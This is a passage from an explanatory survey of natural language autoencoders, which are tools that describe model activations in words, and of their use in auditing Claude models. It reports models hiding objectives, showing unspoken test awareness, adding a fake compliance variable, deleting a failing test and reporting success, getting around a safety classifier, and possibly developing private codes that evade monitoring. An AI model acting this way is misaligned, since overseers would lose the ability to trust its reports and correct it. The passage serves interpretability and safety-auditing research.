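The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector, and the activation replaces a placeholder in that prompt, as in SelfIE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale the activation to a fixed length, which in the open models is much longer than that of an ordinary word vector. They suspect that a large vector passes through the early layers nearly unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it. The verbalizer then writes four or five snippets, about 500 tokens in all.

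The reconstructor keeps only the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt, and its own activation at the last token, r, is the raw material for the reconstruction. This vector can't be used directly. As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out, it comes from reading a prompt with a description in it, so it lies in a different region of the space from the activation it should match. A learned matrix A and vector b move it across, much as in the tuned lens:

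ĥ = A r + b

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation and this reconstruction:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

When both vectors have length 1, the squared distance depends only on the angle between them:

‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2 cos(angle)

The reconstruction error is 0 for a perfect match, 2 for a vector at right angles, and 4 for the opposite direction. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the same range for the reward, with the sign reversed. Because the error depends only on direction, an NLA, like an activation oracle, learns nothing about an activation's size.

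The raw error is hard to interpret, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the mean activation)

Suppose that guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA reduces it to 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. An error of 0.15 also corresponds to a cosine of about 0.93. The cosine is higher than the FVE because it includes what the activations have in common whatever the text is about. In this example, that common part already makes the mean a much closer guess than a vector at right angles would be, and FVE measures only the improvement over the mean.

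### One training step

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer can't. Its output consists of sampled words, and there is no gradient to follow from the error back through a choice of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train it by reinforcement learning, which only needs a score for each finished description. A step goes like this:

1. Collect a batch of activations from texts that the target model has read.
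2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of each activation.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description into a vector, and measure the error.
4. Update the verbalizer so that descriptions with a lower error become more probable.
5. Update the reconstructor by one step of regression, with the descriptions as inputs and the original activations as the correct outputs.

For the open models, step 4 uses an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each description only with the others written for the same activation. Take the activation at the end of the spider prompt, with four invented descriptions and errors:

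| Description | Error | Score relative to the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A question about spiders' legs, with a number coming next | 0.10 | +1.4 |
| Animal trivia, with a number coming next | 0.15 | 0 |
| A riddle about insects | 0.15 | 0 |
| A recipe with a list of quantities | 0.20 | −1.4 |

The average error is 0.15. Each description's score is this average minus its own error, divided by the standard deviation of the errors. Training makes the spider description more probable and the recipe description less probable, without a label identifying spiders as the topic of the text.

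Steps 4 and 5 happen at the same time. The verbalizer's update uses the reconstructor to score descriptions but holds it fixed, and the reconstructor's update does not change the verbalizer. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps, with 256 activations per step and eight descriptions of each, or about a million descriptions.

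Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also apply a logarithm to the reward, originally because Gemma-3-27B produces a few extremely long activation vectors that caused huge errors. Scaling every vector to length 1 has since removed that problem. In informal experiments, leaving out the logarithm slowed training but produced noticeably better writing at the same FVE.

### The warm start and the KL penalty

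Training can't begin from plain copies of the target model, because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense. All the descriptions in a group would be about equally useless, so reinforcement learning could learn little from comparing them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a **warm start** on written summaries. They cut off texts at random points and record the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the same text and lists the features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. For one text that breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude's summary mentions a historical chronicle, a coming cabinet meeting, and the need to complete the name "Joseon". The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

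This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude never sees the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what a model might be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. Their style, short paragraphs under bold headings, persists through the rest of training.

A KL penalty keeps the verbalizer close to this starting point. It compares the verbalizer's current probabilities for the next token with the probabilities it had after the warm start, and subtracts a multiple of the difference from the reward. With the weight that Bazzani and Mossing used:

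objective = reward − 0.01 × KL(verbalizer now ‖ verbalizer after warm start)

If the verbalizer starts writing strings of odd tokens that help the reconstructor, the KL penalty grows, and the gain in reconstruction has to outweigh it. The penalty favours text that the verbalizer would have been likely to write after the warm start, whether or not that text is accurate.

From there, each doubling of the number of training steps raises FVE by about the same amount. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ended training with an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reports a similar final value, with FVE rising from 0.53 to about 0.78 over 800 steps.

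Training an NLA takes far more compute than training an oracle. For Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or nearly 600 GPU-hours, whereas Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B in 90 GPU-hours. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. Describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts.

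### What happens when the summaries are false

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested how much of the final description comes from Claude's guesses. They changed the summaries and then trained as usual, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B.

They first added a sentence to every summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer ended its descriptions with this sentence, but it disappeared within the first 100 of the 780 steps of reinforcement learning. Because the sentence was the same for every activation, it gave the reconstructor no information and used up part of a limited length. Metaphors expressing a love of Carthage, which they also worked into the summaries, disappeared almost as fast.

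The researchers then asked Claude for summaries in which every statement was false. After the warm start, the NLA trained on these summaries had an FVE of only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for one trained on normal summaries. By the end of training, their FVEs were almost equal, at 0.68 and 0.70. But the NLA that started from false summaries still made false statements, and a judge found its claims plausible about a tenth as often as the other NLA's.

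So reinforcement learning removes words that carry no information, but it doesn't reliably replace false words that carry some. Zhang and Turner suggest two ways false descriptions could still help reconstruction. First, Claude nearly always quoted the last token correctly even when told to lie, and that one true detail may be enough for a fairly good reconstruction. An NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraph of each summary, the one about the last token, reached 0.67, which supports this explanation. Second, the false statements may vary with the text in some regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode. Zhang and Turner didn't establish how much each contributes. A larger model might also behave differently, and their training set was a fifth the size of the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for the same model.

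### A private code

Decoding regular falsehoods would be a mild case of a more general problem, which is that the loss does not require the verbalizer and the reconstructor to use words in their usual sense. The verbalizer could write "violin" when an activation encodes a spider and "spider" when it encodes a violin. If the reconstructor had learned the same swap, the reconstructions would be just as good.

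Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turns this into a short proof. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor, and σ any reversible rule for replacing one text with another. If the verbalizer applies σ to its descriptions and the reconstructor first undoes it, the round trip is

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The reconstruction and the FVE are the same no matter how much the new text would mislead a person. Therefore, no FVE can guarantee that the words mean what they seem to mean.

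In early runs without the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some verbalizers degenerate into garbled text while FVE rose. They expect that enough training would eventually produce such a code even with the warm start, though they haven't seen it happen.

To check the finished NLAs for a hidden code, the researchers rewrote the descriptions before giving them to the reconstructor. Rewriting should destroy any information hidden in the exact choice or order of words.

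| Change to the description | Effect on FVE |
| --- | --- |
| Paraphrase it | Small drop |
| Shuffle the bullet points | Small drop |
| Translate it into French | Small drop |
| Rewrite it to be coherent, removing contradictions | Substantial drop |
| Summarise it in two or three sentences | Substantial drop |

For the first three changes, the gap also didn't widen over training. The last two remove content as well as wording, so they should cause a drop even without any code, and the drop is little evidence for or against one.

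These tests are good evidence against a code in spelling, phrasing or order, but weaker evidence against a code like the one in which "violin" stands for spiders. A French translation would contain "violon", and a reconstructor that maps "violin" to spiders might well do the same with the French word.

Denamganaï tried a method that could detect this, swapping in a reconstructor from a different NLA that had never trained with the verbalizer. Each test included a short true account of a conversation and up to eight versions with one or two claims altered. The reconstructor turned the verbalizer's description and all the accounts into vectors, and Denamganaï ranked the accounts by how close their vectors were to the description's. If a verbalizer and its own reconstructor shared private conventions, the outside reconstructor should do worse.

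It did no worse for the NLA of Qwen2.5-7B, but it did worse for the NLA of Gemma-3-12B, at least when the true account appeared in its original wording. This suggests that the Gemma pair had developed some conventions of its own. However, even the right reconstructors were poor at this task, closing less than a third of the gap between their score with an unrelated description and a perfect score, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

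### Copying the input

The verbalizer could also satisfy the loss by writing out the text that the target model has just read, which would be accurate but useless. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model's layers, so given the same text it would produce nearly the same activation. Li and colleagues warned about this kind of text inversion in oracles, but here the training objective directly rewards it.

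Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see some descriptions that quote sentences from the input, but these don't dominate. They argue that a description can't copy a whole training text, because it has fewer than 500 tokens and the texts are longer. With so little room, describing the model's processing may help the reconstructor more than quoting the input.

That argument is less reassuring because the reconstructor doesn't need the whole text. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. A description that quoted a dozen words would thus reach most of the FVE of a good NLA, and descriptions have plenty of room for such a quote.

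They also measured how much the descriptions copy the text. Descriptions from their standard NLA shared an average of 2.8 consecutive tokens with the text, which is very little copying. A variant that received activations from 12 neighbouring positions averaged 11.2 tokens and had an FVE of about 0.8. Copying seems to depend on how easily the verbalizer can recover the exact words, which a single activation usually doesn't preserve. The variant did about as well as the standard NLA on most of their tests, so they don't consider the copying a serious problem for now.

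Counting shared tokens detects only verbatim copying, though. A verbalizer that recovers the gist of the text and paraphrases it would pass, even though its description might contain nothing about the model beyond what the model has read. Šekrst and Geld make the related objection that the reconstructor only needs a description to *identify* the activation. For example, a description might state that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning the words may be enough to identify the activation. Deleting the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a false one that points to the same region, would then not make the reconstruction worse.

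They concede that such claims do sometimes affect the reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description of Opus 4.6 and steered the model with the resulting change in the reconstruction, the model's behaviour changed. Šekrst and Geld argue that the evidence in such a case comes from the intervention, and that the reconstruction score alone would not have provided it. This seems right, so FVE is best used to measure how well training is going, and other tests should be used to check whether the descriptions are true.

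### Five tests with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such tests throughout training. They used five settings in which they could anticipate what an activation encodes, and had a grader check whether the descriptions revealed it. The settings included a classification task, multiple-choice questions containing hints, and conversations from which user traits such as gender or occupation can be inferred. Another concerned "safety sandbagging", where ethical concerns may shape an assistant's answer.

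Bazzani and Mossing describe the hint test in more detail. The target model reads about 30 questions, each with a black square next to one option. The square always marks the right option in some transcripts and always marks a wrong one in others. The descriptions should reveal which kind of transcript the model read. They note that the kind of transcript is a fact about the text. It doesn't show whether the square influenced the model's answer.

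Scores improved with training in all three Claude models, but sometimes only a little. On classification, the Opus 4.6 NLA scored 83 percent after the warm start and 86 percent after reconstruction training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the missing information may be absent from the activation or hard to put into words, or that the test may be noisy.

The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs throughout, but it did best on four of the five tests. Its scores may reflect the fact that Opus is the most capable of the three models, and each NLA had its own training budget. Even so, a higher FVE doesn't show that one model's descriptions are more informative than another's.

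Reconstruction quality and test scores can diverge even within a single training run. Across 12 of Bazzani and Mossing's runs on Qwen3-8B, scores on every test they tracked rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but scores fell for naming the method behind a maths answer and for dating a passage of prose. They suspect that descriptions have limited room, and that details useful to the reconstructor displace details useful to an auditor.

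The writing quality of the Claude NLAs fell steadily, since nothing rewards good writing, and the share of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat. The descriptions generally agreed with the directions that a sparse autoencoder found in the same activations, though this comparison is loose because the descriptions are usually more specific than the autoencoder's concepts. The input text alone would probably be enough to do well on all five tests, so the results can be used to compare NLAs with each other but not to establish that any of them finds privileged information.

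### NLAs as a starting point for oracles

Users can't choose what an NLA's descriptions cover, so someone who wants to know whether a model believes it is being tested may have to read many descriptions before finding one that mentions it. An oracle can answer the question directly. If NLA training teaches a general ability to interpret activations, a trained verbalizer should be a good starting point for an oracle, as Bauer and colleagues hoped.

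Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with Opus 4.6. They fine-tuned versions of the verbalizer from four points in its training on the LatentQA questions. All of the resulting oracles did better than one made by fine-tuning plain Opus 4.6 on the same questions. But more NLA training didn't reliably help, and the version taken straight after the warm start sometimes beat versions that had also gone through reinforcement learning.

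They also compared starting from an NLA with a simpler preparation called **PastLens**, in which the model receives an activation and learns to reproduce the 1 to 50 preceding tokens. This closely resembles the nearby-text task in Karvonen and colleagues' oracle training. PastLens needs no summaries, reconstructor or reinforcement learning. Oracles prepared with it were often as good as those that started from an NLA, and the preparation took less compute.

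After two or three million PastLens training texts, the oracles stopped answering the question in the hint test and tried to reproduce the preceding tokens, as if the later fine-tuning had never happened. Apart from this problem, the results give someone who only wants an oracle little reason to spend the resources an NLA requires, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. However, they used a single narrow set of questions for the final stage, and a more varied set might reveal a difference.

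Small differences between oracles are also hard to measure because simple rewordings of the question moved scores by up to 10 percent in either direction. One wording was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" Another asked whether the assistant had answered that way out of ethical concern, which already contains a possible answer. In one case, an oracle asked about a request to bypass electronic locks invented an explanation about brand names being memorable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find such inventions harder to recognise than those of an NLA, because an oracle can base its answer on a cue in the question.

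### Chalnev's version

Chalnev's system has the same basic loop, from activation to description and back. This is called cycle consistency, after a machine translation technique in which a sentence translated into another language and back should come out about the same. The system describes activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. Its warm start used LatentQA questions and the prediction of nearby tokens, but no summaries. Training then continued with 4,000 steps of GRPO, with four descriptions per activation. Descriptions were limited to 128 tokens.

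The system worked by its own measure. When Chalnev reconstructed activations from their descriptions and compared each reconstruction with 1,000 originals, the closest match was the correct one 95.7 percent of the time.

The descriptions were less impressive. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had a girl called Sarah giving away marbles. It kept the structure of the situation but got the details wrong, much like the text inverter that replaced Pizza Hut Park with the Emirates Stadium. Such a description would be enough to pick out one activation among 1,000 unrelated ones, which illustrates Šekrst and Geld's point about identification.

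Chalnev also checked whether missing information was absent from the activation or only from the description. The target model read arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 = ", and the verbalizer described the activation just before the answer. For two-digit answers, the descriptions never contained the full answer and gave the right first digit 52 percent of the time. A linear probe on the same activations got the first digit right every time, so the activations contained at least that digit even when the verbalizer failed to report it. Probes also did better than the verbalizer on all six classification tasks Chalnev tried, such as telling whether a text was in the past tense.

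Chalnev concluded that the descriptions were mostly guesses about the surrounding text, and that the training rewards such guesses. Chalnev also worried that the verbalizer, like an oracle, might work out an answer that the target model hadn't reached. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the same concerns but judge the method much more favourably overall.

Differences between the systems may explain part of the disagreement. Chalnev's descriptions were about a quarter as long, the target model was far smaller than Opus 4.6, and the warm start didn't teach the verbalizer to write summaries. The average cosine similarity between original and reconstruction was around 0.8, which corresponds to a squared error of 0.40. If guessing the mean gave an error of 0.50, as in the earlier example, the FVE would be only 0.20, but the true figure depends on how similar Qwen's activations are to one another.

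Chalnev compares the descriptions with probes and advises anyone who already knows what they want to ask about an activation to train a probe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead have in mind an auditor who has seen a model do something odd, such as answer an English message in Russian, and doesn't yet know what to ask.

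## Using descriptions to audit models, 2026

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated these replies before the model's release. They looked for recurring themes in the NLA's descriptions, because individual details were often false, and then checked their findings with methods that didn't depend on the descriptions.

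### From strange replies to faulty training data

In one conversation, the model answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka, but that word does not seem to have been the trigger. Russian appeared in the descriptions at positions before "vodka", where the activations could not yet reflect the word. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

They then counted the languages named in the descriptions of five conversations, which had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the descriptions named the language of the reply well before the model started writing it. Other foreign languages rarely came up, so the NLA wasn't naming languages at random.

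The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a mistake in the fine-tuning data, where someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. A model trained on such pairs could learn to look for signs of another language in English messages. They later found training data that matched this description. Retraining the model without those examples would test more directly whether they caused the problem, but the guess was specific enough that the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

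They also studied a fault they call answer thrashing. Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 as the answer to a maths problem, although its working consistently gave 24. They already suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers, and used the NLA to investigate.

### A tool result that the model ignored

In another test, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

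The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and that it later looked back at this answer instead of the tool's. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy at that point and hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

They checked this account with an **attribution graph**, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder direction contributed to an output. A direction for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the problem, and one for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result. The model attended to both when it answered, but more strongly to the first. This confirms the arithmetic part of the account. The conclusion about deception has less support because it depends on the NLA mentioning deception at every position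 where the model represented it.

### Editing a description to steer the model

Researchers can also use an NLA for interventions, because the reconstructor turns any text into a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 usually ends the second line with "rabbit". The descriptions at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. Earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5 had found by other means that that model considers this rhyme in advance.

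The test has four steps:

1. The verbalizer describes the activation h at the line break.
2. The researchers edit the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
3. The reconstructor turns both versions into vectors, and the researchers subtract the original from the edited one to get Δ.
4. They add Δ to the model's activation at the line break, with its length set to a fraction α of the activation's own length, and let the model continue:

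new h = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

With α = 1, this is the formula that Karvonen and colleagues used to give activations to their oracles.

At α = 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the model's couplets, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained on the layer where the earlier work had located the plan. So part of the problem with Opus may be that the researchers edited the wrong layer. The plan may also be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

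This test shows that the reconstructor turns "mouse" into a direction that makes the model write about mice. It is weaker evidence that the verbalizer correctly read "rabbit" in the original activation, because adding such a direction might produce a mouse whatever the model had planned. Running the same edit on an invented description, one that the verbalizer had not written for this activation, would help show whether the result depends on the original description being accurate.

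A second experiment at least shows that the edit does more than make a word more likely. The system prompt contained a line of code that gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers, and the user asked for a random *odd* number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. Without the line of code, it always gave an odd number. According to the descriptions, even numbers earned a reward, and the model appeared to be weighing both kinds of answer and to suspect an alignment test.

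The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of the activation at the last character of the code. This edit changed only whether the descriptions presented even numbers as good or bad. They averaged the resulting vectors and added the average at that token. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often than without the added vector, and more often than with a random vector. All of its answers were still numbers.

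Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading, in which the added vector carries only the content of the edit, and the model responds as it would if told in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the experiment shows that the activation affects the choice, but leaves open whether it encodes a belief, the task instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. The weaker reading seems to explain all the results. How often Opus gives even numbers also depends strongly on the size of the reward, and the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

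Šekrst and Geld see a use for the method as a routine check on individual claims. An auditor would edit one claim about what an activation does and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the auditor marks the claim as unverified. If it does, the auditor steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

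### Measuring unspoken suspicion of a test

Safety tests are informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning that it might be in a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

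To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then judged whether each description referred to an evaluation. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description did. The hard part was distinguishing references to a test from remarks about a task's format. The judge counted "a complex GPQA-style question", which names a science benchmark, but didn't count a remark about the format of Indian chemistry exams. It agreed with two of the authors on 97 percent of 186 descriptions.

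They applied this measure to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. For comparison, they used 50 transcripts of Anthropic employees working with the coding tool Claude Code. Two of these (4 percent) counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Taking this as a rough noise level, they found rates above 5 percent on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never voiced suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16 percent for a test of destructive coding, 26 percent for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1 percent for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

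No one can observe directly whether the model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore made three comparisons in which its suspicion ought to change, and checked whether the measure changed too:

| Comparison | Evaluations | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluations against real use | 16 | Above 5 percent on 10 evaluations, 4 percent on ordinary coding |
| Steering towards or away from "this is a test" | 6 | Rose and fell as expected on all six |
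| Original prompts against more realistic ones | 11 | Equal or lower with the realistic prompts on all 11 |

The steering vector was the difference between activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested and activations on a matched prompt without that statement. For the realistic prompts, Claude rewrote each task as something a real user might send. For example, a multiple-choice question about identifying a compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in the lab and wanted to know which version they had. Several of the differences in this last comparison were small enough to be noise.

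### What the rates mean

A rate of 20 percent on some evaluation doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 20 percent chance of being tested. It doesn't even mean that the model suspects a test in 20 percent of transcripts, because the rate depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. Suppose that a fraction q of all the descriptions one could make for a transcript would mention a test. If the descriptions are independent, the chance that at least one of n does so is

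1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 0.01, this gives about 10 percent with 10 tokens, 40 percent with 50, and 87 percent with 200. The researchers acknowledge that their rule of counting any one of 50 tokens is arbitrary. They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, applying the same rule to each.

The blackmail test shows that a low NLA rate is poor evidence that a model has no suspicions. It was the only evaluation on which the model voiced suspicion in more than 5 percent of transcripts, yet the NLA's rate was lower than the rate of voiced suspicion. Sampling is part of the reason. The responses run to thousands of tokens, and the remark about a test takes up only a small part. If it took up 1 percent of the response, 50 random tokens would miss it completely about 60 percent of the time. But sampling can't be the whole explanation, because descriptions of tokens right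 next to the remark didn't mention a test either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues leave this for future work.

One could instead ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the model might then piece together clues it hadn't combined while responding, and that a deceptive model might lie. They expect a verbalizer to draw fewer conclusions of its own because it receives only one activation at a time, though they call this speculation. They also note that a linear probe might work as well.

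### A belief, or a response to test-like text?

Šekrst and Geld object that none of the three comparisons tests the NLA's claim that the model *believes* it is being tested. An activation that encoded artificial prompts or a benchmark's format would change in the same way.

The objection is strong against two of the comparisons, evaluations with real use and original prompts with rewritten ones, because the text differs in both. A chemistry question rewritten as a message from the lab gives the model less reason to suspect a test, but it also looks less like an exam question. The judge's criteria make this worse because they don't separate recognising that a question is in the style of GPQA from believing that one is being evaluated. The verbalizer might even have recognised the benchmark itself, since it started as a copy of Opus 4.6 and could have recovered the gist of the question from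 the activation.

Steering is harder to explain this way, because the prompt stays the same. A rise in the measure after researchers add the vector may show only that the verbalizer can name a planted concept. The fall after they subtract it is more informative, because it suggests that whatever led to the mentions of testing overlaps with the model's representation of a statement that it is being tested. But subtracting a vector can have side effects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, in the later model Claude Opus 4.8, subtracting unrelated control vectors also made the model voice suspicion less often, and one of them did so about as much as the vectors for testing.

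The evidence supports the claim that Opus 4.6 represents many evaluations as test-like, but only partly supports the claim that it believes it is being tested. This may be enough for a company deciding how far to trust a safety test, provided that the representation affects behaviour. There is some evidence that it does. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that subtracting vectors related to evaluation modestly increased misaligned behaviour, mostly in helping people with misuse. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. But those experiments used vectors made from pairs of prompts, so they don't test whether behaviour changes in the transcripts that an NLA flags.

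### An auditing game with a known answer

Researchers know the right answer when they audit a model organism, which they don't when they look for evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed biases of reward models and to hide that it does so. Marks and colleagues had built this model for an auditing game, in which an auditor has to discover its hidden objective.

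The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because this model didn't know about the original game. The agent could talk to the target model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, or search the training data. To win, it had to establish that the target knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that the target puts chocolate in recipes.

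In an earlier version of the game, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the fabricated documents about reward models, but failed with one trained on other text. This raised the worry that the tool mainly helped the agent search for incriminating data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both the NLA and the sparse autoencoder only on generic text.

The results depended on what the agent could search:

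| Training data available | Effect of the NLA |
| --- | --- |
| None | Agents won 12 to 15 percent of the time with it, and less than 3 percent without it |
| Pretraining text only | No benefit, because searching the text already worked well |
| Pretraining text and all later training data | Agents won more often with it |

In a typical successful audit without training data, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and then read the descriptions across the response. Some of them labelled the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any condition. It had a direction for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea connecting this habit to the target's others. The NLA helped agents make this connection, but it didn't help them find significantly more of the habits themselves.

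The agents did better with only the pretraining text than with all the data. They tended to assume that the problem came from later training, so they searched that data first when they had it. With only the pretraining text, they often searched for "reward model" and found the fabricated documents almost immediately.

A win rate of 12 to 15 percent is a clear improvement, but at that rate an auditor relying on a single investigation would usually fail. The grading may also have raised the rate somewhat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended the earlier rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. Agents with a sparse autoencoder could also benefit from this change, though they had less such evidence to report.

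The verbalizer may also have drawn on its own knowledge, because it started as a copy of the target model and its weights already contained knowledge of the fabricated documents. Li and colleagues had found that verbalizers sometimes answer from facts they have learned themselves, even when the activations can't contain those facts. The results varied by layer, which is some evidence against this explanation. An NLA trained just before the middle of the network mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes named the fictional study. One trained two-thirds of the way through often named individual biases but never mentioned the general idea. Both had the same starting knowledge, and earlier research had found directions for reward-model bias at the first of these layers but not at later ones. The difference therefore probably comes from the activations, although running the verbalizer without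 them would test this more directly.

An auditor may not care much whether the knowledge came from the activation or from the verbalizer's copy of the weights, since either would reveal what the target had learned. But the choice of layer matters a great deal, because in a real audit no one knows in advance which layer holds the hidden objective, and an NLA for the wrong layer could miss it.

### From case studies to monitoring

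Anthropic used an early verbalizer of this kind in its safety assessment of Mythos Preview. Anthropic used it to describe the activation at the colon after "Assistant", where the model often stores information about its coming response, rather than activations at random tokens. After removing scenarios that mentioned testing, Anthropic found evaluation awareness in 7.6 percent of the model's turns in automated audits, and the model didn't voice it in most of these. Another 9.4 percent of turns were ambiguous. In employees' use of Claude Code, Anthropic found evaluation awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3 percent.

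A separate probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with these judgements. Anthropic describes the probe as noisy, but the weak agreement also casts some doubt on the descriptions. The cases where both methods flagged the same transcript are more convincing. In one, a user asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium on a darknet market. The model refused and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the descriptions called the conversation a safety evaluation.

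The system card also reports cases of cheating in which the descriptions mentioned a grader and the model's text did not. In one training task, the model used macros despite instructions not to, then added an unused variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Descriptions of these tokens called the variable a "compliance marker" and a trick to get past automatic checks. A person reading the code would probably have guessed this without the descriptions.

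In another task, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Descriptions at about 10 percent of the tokens referred to grading, such as a penalty for deleting tests. The sparse autoencoder found a direction related to knowingly breaking rules, but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the descriptions because they recurred often, and suspected that its sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned the concept. But recurrence doesn't show that the descriptions were right, because the system prompt had told the model that most of its reward depended on passing the tests, and the verbalizer could have picked this up at many positions. Anthropic did not test whether the awareness affected what the model did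 in either case.

Sparse autoencoders and natural-language descriptions sometimes suggest different interpretations. When a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script, the model planned to leave a place for the user to add it later. Sparse autoencoder directions for secrecy and evasion became active, but the descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model represented that it was getting round a check but did not regard this as wrong. This interpretation fits both results but was not tested with either tool.

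In May 2026, Anthropic applied an NLA to Opus 4.8's training on a much larger scale. It sampled 50 tokens from each of tens of thousands of training episodes, which would require at least a million descriptions. One classifier looked for reasoning about a grader, and a second assessed whether the model was trying to exploit the grader instead of doing the task.

In around 5 percent of episodes, Anthropic found awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned. The rate of apparently exploitative awareness was 0.5 percent, but this included episodes whose prompts did mention grading, and Anthropic considers many of those cases fairly harmless. Other early experiments give Anthropic some confidence that the NLA didn't simply invent the awareness, but it doesn't trust the pipeline to give precise rates. The sampling could make the 5 percent figure too low, and the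 classifiers could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic published the results mainly as a sign that reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough to detect this kind of awareness.

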